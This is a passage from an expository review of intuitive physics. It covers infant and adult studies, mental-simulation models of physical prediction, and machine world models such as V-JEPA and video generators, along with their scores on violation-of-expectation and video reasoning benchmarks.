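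Other measures may help to separate surprise from interest. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) recorded how often six-month-olds looked towards another person during an event. The infants did this more often when the experimenters had secretly swapped one object for another.

Infants may have a real expectation about how objects behave but make little use of it when deciding what to do. Neil Berthier and colleagues showed this in 2000 with older children. A ball rolled behind a screen with four doors, and a wall that would stop it stuck out above the screen. Two-year-olds did no better than chance at choosing the door next to the wall, even though infants of about six months look longer when a ball seems to pass through a solid barrier. The argument about generalisation requires understanding that guides action,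 which looking times do not measure.

### The failed replication on helpers

The best-known replication failure concerns the further claim that infants judge agents by how they treat others. J. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported in 2007 that infants who had watched a character try to climb a hill were more likely to reach for a second character that had pushed it up than for a third that had pushed it down.

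ManyBabies, a group of laboratories, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and analysed the choices of 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Of these, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

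*Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a later meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants, still found that 64% preferred characters who helped, comforted or acted fairly. But larger studies found smaller effects, and the analysis combined many kinds of scene. For the hill experiment, the coordinated replication is better evidence because the laboratories followed one plan registered in advance.

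The failure does not affect the findings about hidden objects, solidity, launching or efficient action, which depend on infants' looking and not on whom they prefer. An infant could understand that the climber wants to reach the top without preferring whoever helps. The result is still a reason to be cautious about other famous findings from small samples, including Woodward's.

### What adults use in an unfamiliar game

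The Frostbite comparison could not separate people's understanding of objects and goals from their other experience. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) came closer to doing so by changing a game so that particular kinds of knowledge no longer helped players.

In Dubey and colleagues' game, the player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to fetch a key and take it to a door, avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Nobody told the players the aim. They made several versions with the same layout and the same shortest route, and 120 different people played each one.

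| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks similar to platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as spikes that look like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
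| Objects appear as plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these kinds of visual knowledge are useless at once | 20 | 40 |

Recognising an object's function helped players to guess the aim. Almost everyone who played the original game fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when the key and door were plain blocks. Being able to tell which things were objects helped even more. When decoys hid the objects, players no longer knew which places were worth exploring.

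Dubey and colleagues made two further versions to test physics and motor habits. One turned the whole picture by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, and the other reversed the arrow keys. Each took players about three minutes, compared with 1.8 for the original. Unfamiliar gravity slowed people down, but no more than unfamiliar controls did, and much less than hidden objects. The change in gravity was mild, though, because gravity still worked consistently and players could adjust to it. Knowing how things fall helped little in the hardest version in the table, where gravity and the controls were normal but players could not tell what the objects were and needed 20 minutes.

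Dubey and colleagues also checked whether people slowed down simply because the altered games were harder to look at. They trained a reinforcement learning program, which started with no knowledge of the world, on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding objects, their functions or the places to walk made no significant difference to the program. It needed about twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns alike. This supports the view that people slowed down because they could no longer use their knowledge. The check is imperfect, since the full game was too hard for the program and the averages included only successful training runs.

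Dubey and colleagues also observe that infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the order of their importance in the game: first objects, then similarity, then the identity and uses of particular things. The order has so few steps that the match could easily be a coincidence.

The experiment shows that adults rely heavily on earlier knowledge in a new environment, but much of that knowledge has little to do with infancy. A player learns from culture that keys open doors, and probably from other games that spikes kill. The study also left out the understanding of other people's goals.

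Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

### Where adults' intuitive physics goes wrong

Adults also make systematic mistakes about physics. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball moves in a straight line after it leaves the tube, but between a third and a half of the students, depending on the shape of the tube, drew a path that kept curving. Many people also believe that a ball dropped by someone walking will fall straight down, but it keeps moving forward as it falls.

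People judge motion more accurately when they can see it. Mary Kaiser and colleagues found in 1985 that many people who drew a curved path for a ball picked the straight path as natural when they saw the alternatives in motion. People may therefore recognise events using a better understanding than they can express, which is relevant to whether they predict events by mental simulation.

In a further experiment in 1986, Kaiser and colleagues tested whether people apply what they understand about familiar problems to an unfamiliar one. Students were more accurate about the path of water leaving a curved hose, which they had seen many times, than about the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, although the two problems have the same answer. Solving the hose problem first did not help them with the ball problem, nor did solving two familiar problems. Students who had formally studied physics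 were more likely to get the ball problem right.

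## How can people and machines predict what objects will do?

People may judge motion better by watching it than by drawing it because they normally predict events by imagining how they unfold, and use explicit ideas about physics only when a question calls for them. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) built a computer model of this idea in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* and compared its predictions with people's judgements. They call the proposed mental mechanism an "intuitive physics engine", after the physics engines that move objects in video games.

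### A rough, noisy simulation

A physics engine starts from a description of each object, including its shape, position, mass and velocity. It applies simple rules for gravity, friction and collisions over a very short interval, then does the same again from the new positions. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that the mind works similarly but has to allow for uncertainty, because people never see exactly where things are. A prediction then takes three steps:

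1. Sample one possible version of the scene from the range that fits what the person sees.
2. Step it forward in time until the event has happened or clearly won't.
3. Repeat this several times and count the outcomes.

Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, write the second step as

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ Φ(*s*ₜ).

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the scene at time *t*, Φ is the engine, and ~ means the engine draws the next state at random from a range of possibilities. The randomness matters most in collisions, whose results are hard to foresee. If an event happens in *k* out of *N* runs, its estimated probability is *k*/*N*.

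Suppose a block lies near the edge of a table and will fall if its centre of mass is beyond the edge. The centre of mass looks 1 cm inside the edge, but the observer's perceptual error has a standard deviation of 2 cm. The block will fall if its centre of mass is at least half a standard deviation further out than it looks. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of this is about 0.31. If the centre of mass looks 3 cm inside the edge, the probability drops to about 0.07. A simulation without noise would predict that the block will not fall in either case.

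People may run only a few simulations for each judgement. Battaglia and colleagues estimated about three to seven, based on the variation in people's answers. Someone who ran five simulations of the first block would see no fall in any of them about 16% of the time, and might then call the block safe.

### How well the model fits people's judgements

In the main experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. The model included perceptual error with a standard deviation of 20% of a block's shorter side, and small pushes about as strong as a light tap. Its predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings. Without the error and the pushes, the correlation was 0.64.

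People were often wrong about the towers, and the noisy model was wrong in similar ways. One delicately balanced tower would stand, but people rated it among the least stable. The model also predicted that it would fall, because almost any small change in the blocks' positions brings it down.

Battaglia and colleagues chose the noise settings that best fitted these ratings, so the 0.92 alone is not strong evidence. The same settings also worked for a different question, which is stronger evidence. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of towers. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, the model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a version that ignored weight.

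Battaglia and colleagues also tested whether people instead judge towers from visible features, such as height. Combinations of these features predicted people's answers less well in every experiment, but the combinations were simple, and a large network trained on many towers might find better ones. People might also rely on memory. Smith and colleagues report that when people judge which of two colliding objects is heavier, a weighted average of only 50 remembered collisions matches their performance. They doubt that memory could work for towers, because blocks can be stacked in too many ways.

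### Why critics doubt it

In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021) accept that people sometimes simulate events but argue that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning. If somebody shakes a closed box full of objects, people know that the objects are still inside. A simulation would have to work through all the collisions to predict this, whereas a rule that things stay in closed containers gives the answer at once.

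People can sometimes make predictions even when they know too little to run a simulation. If an airline loses a locked suitcase for three days and it turns up battered in another city, its owner can be sure that the shirt inside is still there, despite having no idea what happened to the suitcase. Similarly, a person can predict that an eel will stay in a closed tank without knowing how eels swim.

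Davis and colleagues also point to systematic errors. People often misjudge balance beams, which follow the same physics as block towers, and the perceptual noise in Battaglia's model cannot explain the mistakes. People also do very badly when asked to draw the path of a pendulum bob after its string is cut, but they do well when asked only to place a bucket to catch it. Smith and colleagues suggest that diagrams and explanations engage a separate, more abstract kind of reasoning. This fits the pendulum result, but the theory is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance which tasks engage the simulator.

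In other experiments, people accepted outcomes that no simulation could produce. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) showed 100 people a tower of ten blocks and four pictures of fallen blocks. Three of the pictures were impossible, for example because a block was missing or had changed shape. Although the original tower stayed on the screen, people chose the right picture in an average of 6.33 out of 14 trials, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. A simulation of the fall should end with the same blocks it started with, but people may be able to simulate a fall without having access to all its details afterwards.

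In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) tested whether people's physical judgements obey the laws of probability. In their videos, a sphere falls towards a hole in a field of grass while a cannonball flies towards the sphere. On average, people gave a 37.4% probability that the sphere would land on the grass, but a 44.7% probability that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then land on the grass. The second probability cannot be higher, because every case of the second outcome is also a case of the first. Someone who estimated both probabilities by counting outcomes in the same set of simulations could not make this error. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new physical tasks but not in others.

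### Simulating only part of the scene

Supporters of the theory replied that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. A question about the sphere and the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so some people may leave it out. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, put this into an equation. Let *H* be the cannonball hitting the sphere, *G* the sphere landing on the grass, and *S* the person including the cannonball in the simulation. Then

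*p*(*G*) = *p*(*S*)[*p*(*H*)*p*(*G*|*H*) + (1 − *p*(*H*))*p*(*G*|not *H*)] + (1 − *p*(*S*))*p*(*G*|not *H*).

The first part covers people who simulate the cannonball, and the second covers those who leave it out and so judge as if it had missed. Suppose the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting, and the sphere lands on the grass 90% of the time after a hit and 10% of the time otherwise. The true probability that the sphere lands on the grass is 74%, and the probability that the cannonball hits and the sphere then lands on the grass is 72%. If 13% of judgements leave out the cannonball, the average estimate for the grass alone drops to about 66%, so the combined event seems more likely even though nobody has miscounted.

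Bass and colleagues tested the equation with 60 people and 15 scenes. In the best fit, people included the cannonball 87% of the time, and the equation's predictions of how the error varied between scenes correlated with the results at 0.91. People made the error mainly in scenes like those in the original study, as the equation predicts, but also in a few where it predicts little or no error.

People may have to leave details out of their mental simulations because their imagination is limited. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) reports nine experiments in which 313 people had to imagine how objects would keep moving. They were accurate with one object, but with two their answers fitted a model that moves only one object at a time. People therefore probably don't simulate the whole collapse of a ten-block tower, although simulating a few early movements might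 be enough to judge whether it will fall.

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose how people could decide what to include in a mental simulation. Their model of a ball falling through obstacles starts with only the ball and the floor. As the simulated ball moves, the model checks the area around it, adds any obstacle it finds there, and gradually forgets obstacles it no longer needs. A rival model chooses in advance the obstacles that affect the final answer.

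Chen and colleagues compared the two models by asking people where the ball would land and then testing their memory for the obstacles. In one experiment, the ball was sure to hit some obstacles that made no difference to where it landed. People remembered these well, as the just-in-time model predicts. Its predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, while the rival model's correlated at −0.65. The experiment was much simpler than most everyday scenes, because there was only one ball and the obstacles never moved.

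Partial simulation explains how people could cope with crowded scenes and why their judgments sometimes break the laws of probability. It doesn't explain the lost suitcase, for which a rule works better. People probably use both simulation and rules. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that the mind has a specialised system for physical prediction, but acknowledges that this system might use general rules instead of simulation.

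### Four designs for machines

A machine can likewise predict events with a simulator that people have written, or learn from data how things usually change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes both approaches. The four main designs differ in how much their builders supply:

| Design | Input | What is built in | What it must learn or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied physics engine | Video of objects | Objects, 3D space and the laws of motion | The mass, friction, shape and position of particular objects |
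| Object-interaction network | The state of each object | Separate objects, and one rule shared by all pairs | How objects affect each other |
| Latent prediction | Video with parts hidden | A grid of small patches in space and time | What to encode, and how to predict it |
| Video generation | Video, often with text | Usually a similar grid | How everything visible looks and moves |

### Fitting a supplied physics engine to video

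Wu, Yildirim and colleagues (2015), in *Galileo*, built a system around a 3D physics engine. The engine already contains the laws of motion, so the system only has to find the hidden properties of the objects in a video, such as their mass and friction. It looks for properties θ that make

*P*(θ | video) ∝ *P*(video | θ) *P*(θ)

large. This means that the simulated motion should match the video and the properties should be plausible to begin with. The system uses a search method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly changes the properties at random, runs the engine again and tends to keep changes that improve the result.

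Such a system can work out the friction on a block from a video of it sliding down a ramp, but not the block's mass, because mass has no effect on the acceleration. If the ramp slopes at 30 degrees and the block accelerates at 3.2 metres per second squared, the coefficient of friction must be about 0.2. If the block then hits another object, the system can work out their relative masses from the collision.

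This design makes it easy to ask what would happen if something were different. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air, where people see at once that the dive would be a catastrophe without water below. With an engine, a programmer can remove the water and rerun the simulation.

A physics engine's main weakness is that it can only simulate what its programmers have provided for. Davis and colleagues observe that few engines can handle a tangled string, and that doors are so difficult that most game designers make them move without simulating the physics. Even good robot simulators often differ from reality. The system also has to identify the objects before it can simulate them, and a mistake at that stage carries over into every prediction.

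### Learning how objects interact

The Interaction Network, which Peter Battaglia and colleagues introduced in 2016 after he had moved to DeepMind, learns the rules of motion instead. It receives a list of objects with their positions, velocities and properties. One small neural network, *f*, calculates the effect of each object on each other object it can influence. A second, *g*, adds up the effects on an object and predicts its next velocity:

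*e*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ), next velocity of object *j* = *g*(*o*ⱼ, Σᵢ *e*ᵢⱼ).

Here *o*ᵢ and *o*ⱼ are the states of two objects and *e*ᵢⱼ is the effect of the first on the second. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities. Because the network uses the same *f* for every pair instead of learning a separate rule for each, it can handle more objects than it was trained on.

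The true velocities usually come from a conventional simulator, so the network can learn that simulator's mistakes. Its predictions can also become inaccurate over long periods, because each one becomes the input for the next. An error that grows by 5% at every step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. In 2020, Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues extended the approach to liquids and sand by treating them as thousands of particles. They added noise to the training inputs so that the network would learn to correct small errors before they grew.

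Real video doesn't come with a list of objects, so some later systems learn to divide the picture into objects. PLATO, a DeepMind model from 2022, instead received the outline of each object. If a system merges two objects that touch, it cannot predict how one pushes the other. Bass and colleagues noted in 2022 that learned simulators often failed outside the kinds of scene in their training data. They suggested that such systems might do better if they stopped trying to predict every detail and took the same shortcuts as people.

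### Predicting an encoding of the video

Latent prediction does without a list of objects. The network predicts an abstract encoding of the missing parts of a video, not the pixels themselves. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, use V-JEPA, which Meta released in 2024, as their example of this approach. V-JEPA's training hides large parts of a video and minimises

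*L* = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *m*) − sg[*Ē*(*y*)]‖₁.

An encoder *E* turns the visible part *x* into a list of numbers. A predictor *P* uses these numbers and the positions *m* of the hidden patches to estimate the encoding of the hidden part *y*. The loss *L* is the sum of the absolute differences between this estimate and the encoding that a second encoder, *Ē*, produces from the actual video.

The second encoder is a slowly changing average of recent versions of the first. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training doesn't adjust *Ē* directly to reduce the loss. Without such precautions, both encoders could give every video the same encoding, which would make the loss zero even though the network had learned nothing.

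V-JEPA can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. But that ability may also lead it to leave out a small gap between a block and its support that determines whether the block falls. It also produces only one encoding even when several futures are possible. Its training hides the same areas throughout a clip, so it mostly learns to fill in missing areas. To train it to forecast, researchers have to hide all the later frames.

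The encoding is also hard to interpret. Punzo and colleagues train small networks, called probes, to extract physical information from it. They point out that a successful probe shows that the encoding contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

V-JEPA 2 (2025) and V-JEPA 2.1 (2026) keep the basic method but, according to Punzo and colleagues, train at a larger scale and encode in more detail what is where at each moment. Meta also trained a version of V-JEPA 2 to predict how the encoding changes after a robot's action, so that a robot can compare possible actions before choosing one.

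### Generating the video itself

Other networks predict what the video will look like. VideoMAE, for example, learns by filling in the missing pixels of a partly hidden video. These networks are usually trained to minimise the squared error of each pixel, which works poorly when the future is uncertain. If a ball is equally likely to go left or right at a fork in its track, the prediction with the lowest expected error shows a faint ball on both tracks, even though the ball can take only one.

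Diffusion models avoid this by learning to remove noise. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, give the training loss as

*L* = E‖ε − ε_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*)‖².

Training adds random noise ε to a real video to make a noisy video *x*ₜ, which is noisier at higher *t*. The network ε_θ estimates the noise, and the loss is the average squared error of its estimate (E stands for the average). To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Different starting noise leads to different videos, so the ball can go left in one and right in another.

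This objective rewards accuracy on every visible detail, whether or not it matters physically. A ball 20 pixels wide covers only 0.12% of a 512-by-512-pixel frame, so a network may reduce its loss more by improving the background than by getting the ball's path right. Yuan and colleagues note that video diffusion models still often produce physically implausible results, even when the videos look impressive.

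Early video diffusion models used convolutional networks, which mainly combine information from neighbouring areas of the video. Yuan and colleagues describe a shift to transformers, which can relate distant parts of a video directly and have made longer videos possible. The training loss still has no explicit rule about solidity or gravity.

Researchers have also tried to make image generators work more like the proposed simulator in people's minds. A generator asked to show a scene several seconds ahead may produce the final image without simulating what happens in between. *Chain of Time* (2025) proposes generating a series of intermediate images, each a short time after the last. Shorter steps may be easier to predict, but as with Interaction Networks, a mistake in one image can affect all the later ones.

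## How well do machines predict physical events?

Researchers often use a version of the violation-of-expectation test to compare systems as different as V-JEPA, video generators and chatbots that accept video. In other tests, systems must predict what will happen next, or judge what would have happened without a particular object.

### Surprise as prediction error

For a machine that predicts video, surprise is the size of its prediction error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, calculate it in three steps:

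1. The model takes in some frames of a video and predicts the encoding of the frames that come next.
2. It encodes the frames that actually come next. Its surprise is the average difference between the predicted and the actual encoding.
3. The window moves forward, and the model repeats the process until the video ends.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a matched pair of videos as

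*S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible),

where *E* is the average surprise over a video. The model passes if *S* is positive, so guessing gets 50% of pairs right. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and the average error is 0.49 when the ball comes out at the other side and 0.52 when it vanishes. The score is 0.03, and the model passes. The videos have to match because prediction error depends on much besides physics. A busy street is harder to predict than an empty room, whether or not anything impossible happens there.

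Scores also depend on the frame rate and the amount of context. Many of these models process 16 frames at a time, which covers one second of video at 16 frames per second, so the model loses track of anything hidden for longer. At 5 frames per second, the same 16 frames cover about three seconds, but fast movements become jerky. For each model and physical property, Garrido and colleagues used the amount of context that gave the best score, so their results show each model's best performance.

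Researchers test multimodal language models, which accept images or video but answer in text, by asking which of two videos is impossible or whether a single video is plausible. They use questions because these models don't produce a prediction error for video frames.

### V-JEPA's results

Garrido and colleagues applied the method to V-JEPA, which learns by predicting encodings of hidden parts of ordinary videos. Without being trained to recognise impossible events, it picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. The figure was 66% on GRASP, which also uses simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage.

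VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although both were much larger than V-JEPA. Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's advantage to predicting an abstract encoding. But VideoMAEv2 was also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what each model predicts.

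To see which properties V-JEPA had learned, they compared five smaller versions of it with 20 untrained networks:

| Test | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects continue to exist when hidden | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Objects move along continuous paths | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Objects need support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
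| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Moving objects keep moving (inertia) | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Objects continue to exist when hidden | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no reliable gain for collisions, solidity or constant colour on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. It therefore did best when the violation involved a single object and worst when one object affected another. Four-month-old infants already seem to expect one solid object to stop another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that V-JEPA's clips of three to four seconds are too short. The untrained networks scored 58% on support, which shows that some pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics.

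On the private test set of IntPhys, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online on every physical property tested. Both the model and the people did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

V-JEPA needed little variety in its training data. It scored above 70% on every IntPhys property tested after training on only 128 hours of instructional videos, though it went through them about 2,000 times because Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training equal to 30 years of video. The type of video mattered more. Training on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing something, gave results close to chance. Videos of activities such as basketball worked better, and instructional videos worked best.

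Larger models usually did better, but one with only 115 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) exceeded 85% on IntPhys. Hiding random parts of the video during training, instead of large blocks, lowered the IntPhys score by about five points, whereas the same change lowers accuracy at classifying videos by about 20 points.

### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic lighting, detailed backgrounds and, in many videos, a moving camera. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their shape and structure, move continuously and do not pass through each other. In every scene, something is out of sight part of the time.

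The videos come in sets of four so that appearance alone does not reveal the answer. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way, and it either continues straight or changes direction. It can continue straight only if the brick is absent and change direction only if the brick is present. A system that always treats one of these motions as odd will therefore get half the cases wrong.

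Models that had done well on IntPhys did badly on the new test:

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. People rated each video separately, and the human score is based on a majority vote among three raters. On another set of videos, whose answers are not public, people scored 92.4% and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%. That set has only 172 pairs, so someone guessing could reach 56%.

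By late 2026, scores on IntPhys 2 had improved only moderately. Yoo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *PhysTrace*, asked general models directly whether each video was possible. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 59.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 53.6%. V-JEPA 2 scored 49 to 50% in their tests. They also found that in seven of the 506 pairs the "possible" and "impossible" videos were identical.

Their own system, PhysTrace, reached 67.2%. It divides a video into overlapping two-second windows. For each window, a multimodal language model generates one description of what the window shows and another of what it should show, given the important events so far. A second model measures how well the second description fits the actual video, and the worst fit in any window becomes the video's score. PhysTrace labels the lower-scoring video in each pair as the impossible one.

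Memory accounts for most of the gain. When Yoo and colleagues removed the record of earlier events, accuracy fell to 50.4%. It was 64.6% when the system recorded everything and 67.2% when it recorded only new objects, new movements and meaningful changes. A system needs to remember a hidden object because it can matter several seconds later, but may lose track of it among irrelevant details.

Comparing PhysTrace with the general models is not quite fair, because it compares two matched videos while they judged each video alone. If judgements vary like ordinary measurement errors, a system that judges about 60% of single videos correctly would judge about 64% of pairs correctly. PhysTrace scored 66.4% when it used Gemini 3.8 Flash for its descriptions, so its real advantage over asking Gemini directly may be only a few points.

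Video models may also contain information that their predictions do not use. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes trained on the encodings of several models were about 55 to 68% accurate on IntPhys 2. Video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and similar models. Even with this extra training, every model scored far below people.

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, November 2026) presents IntPhys-X, a test that also uses sound. In one task, a system must match the sound of two drum strikes to a video that shows two strikes rather than three. On tasks of this kind, Google's Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3% and people averaged 94.8%.

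In the hardest IntPhys-X task, a system first learns which sounds go with which movements of three cups. It then hears a sequence of sounds and must work out where a ball under one of the cups ends up. People chose the right picture 84.4% of the time, but no model did better than guessing. Gemini-4 Argon did better than guessing on an easier task in which counting the movements was enough.

Part of the difficulty is that some of the models received only a few frames per second. When people watched at two frames per second, their accuracy at judging whether sound and picture were synchronised also fell, from 95.0% to 72.1%.

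### What the surprise scores measure

V-JEPA's score may have dropped from 98% to 54% because realistic scenes are harder to see or remember. The drop could also mean that the high score on IntPhys partly reflected something other than physics. An object that suddenly jumps to another place breaks the laws of physics, but it also moves in a way that is rare in ordinary video.

Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, separated physical plausibility from basic motion statistics by changing possible videos in ways that preserved those statistics. They flipped some videos left to right, which leaves the physics possible. They turned others upside down or played them backwards, which makes them impossible wherever gravity or momentum matters. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise increased for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for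 the mirror images, as it should. On IntPhys, it increased for the mirror images but not for the impossible versions. V-JEPA's score on IntPhys, its best result, is therefore weaker evidence of physical understanding than its lower score on GRASP.

A prediction error may also come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai marked the areas where the possible and impossible versions differ, from the moment they diverge, and compared the score for those areas with the usual score for the whole frame. V-JEPA divides each frame into a grid of patches, 196 in one of their models. If the violation covers four patches, it contributes only about 2% of the average, so small errors elsewhere can outweigh it. In one pair, the score was 0.069 at the violation but −0.017 for the whole frame.

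They tested an early version of a V-JEPA model that they were training on infants' head-camera videos. For 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, the test set that DeepMind created for PLATO, the results were:

| | Correct at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the whole frame | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong for the whole frame | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. The model was right on only 44% of pairs by the whole-frame score and 47% by the local one, so this rate of disagreement may not hold for a successful model. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, although accuracy was still near 50%. Agreement between the scores therefore doesn't show that a model has learned physics, since both can be wrong.

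Xu and Cai's comparison of four models shows that whole-frame scores can exaggerate or hide what a model has learned. A V-JEPA model trained on another set of infants' videos scored about 80% on continuous movement when they measured the whole frame, but only 54% when they measured just the violation, so much of its apparent success must have come from elsewhere in the picture. For a much larger V-JEPA model trained on ordinary online video, accuracy rose from about 68% on the whole frame to 73% at the violation.

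Sometimes the prediction error at the moment of the violation is larger for the possible event than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest, without having tested it, that this may happen when an object moves in the possible video but not in the impossible one. A moving ball is harder to predict than the empty background left after a ball vanishes, even for a system that expects the ball to be there.

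*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system that scored far higher on IntPhys 2 without predicting video or learning physics. It uses four networks trained only on still images. Each network turns every frame into a list of numbers, so a video becomes a path through the space of possible lists. The system measures how irregular the path is, for example how sharply it turns, and chooses the more irregular video as the impossible one.

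The four networks each scored between 59% and 62%. Using the answer of the most confident network for each pair raised accuracy to 93.3%, close to the human score. If the networks made independent mistakes, at least one would be right on about 98% of pairs, so this rule would have to choose a correct network almost every time. A majority vote scored 77.5%. Internò and colleagues do not claim that the networks represent physics. They point out that a reversed video follows the same path backwards and is just as smooth, so the method cannot detect events that are impossible only because they run backwards in time.

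A score near 50% on these tests suggests that a system has not learned to detect the violations, at least in a way its output reveals. But a high score doesn't show that the system uses physics to detect them. Punzo and colleagues describe a similar problem in tests where models answer questions about videos. One remedy is MVP, a benchmark that asks the same question about two nearly identical videos with opposite answers and gives credit only if both answers are right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses yes or no at random gets credit for 25% of the pairs on average.

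### Predicting outcomes and imagining alternatives

A robot usually needs to predict what will happen next rather than recognise that something impossible has just happened. In *PhysMind*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used two existing tests to compare how well general models and specialised systems make such predictions.

The first, CLEVRER, consists of five-second computer-generated videos of simple objects sliding and colliding on a flat surface. Its questions ask why something happened, what will happen next, or what would have happened if one object had been missing. Each question offers several statements, and the system must judge all of them correctly to score. Yang and colleagues used 4,280 questions about 1,000 videos:

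| System | Explanation | Prediction | Alternative events | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 7.2% | 25.4% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3% | 42.7% | 16.6% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9% | 61.8% | 25.4% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 51.3% | 67.2% |
| PhysMind | 77.0% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 72.6% |

GPT-5.5 predicted the next events better than any other system in the study, but it had much more trouble with alternative, or counterfactual, events. A system can often predict what comes next by extending movements already visible in the video. But if an object had been missing, objects that never touch in the video might have collided, so the system must work out movements it has not seen.

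Gemini 3 Flash scored 19.2% overall without seeing the videos, compared with 11.3% for random answers, so the questions give some clues. Gemini models received the whole clip, but models that don't accept video received eight still frames, which make it harder to judge speeds and the timing of collisions.

### Rebuilding the scene as a simulation

PhysMind does better on alternative events because it turns the video into a simulation that it can change and run again. Like Galileo, it relies on laws of motion that people supplied, but it combines them with a multimodal language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and needs no training on the test. It works in four stages:

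1. Existing computer vision programs find each object, follow it through the video and reconstruct its three-dimensional shape and position. The language model describes the objects and chooses suitable corrections, such as keeping them all on the same surface.
2. An optimiser searches for the initial speeds, friction, bounciness and mass ratios that make the simulated movements match the video most closely.
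3. The language model reads the question and decides whether to inspect the simulation, continue it beyond the end of the video, or remove an object and run it again.
4. The model answers using the resulting list of movements and collisions.

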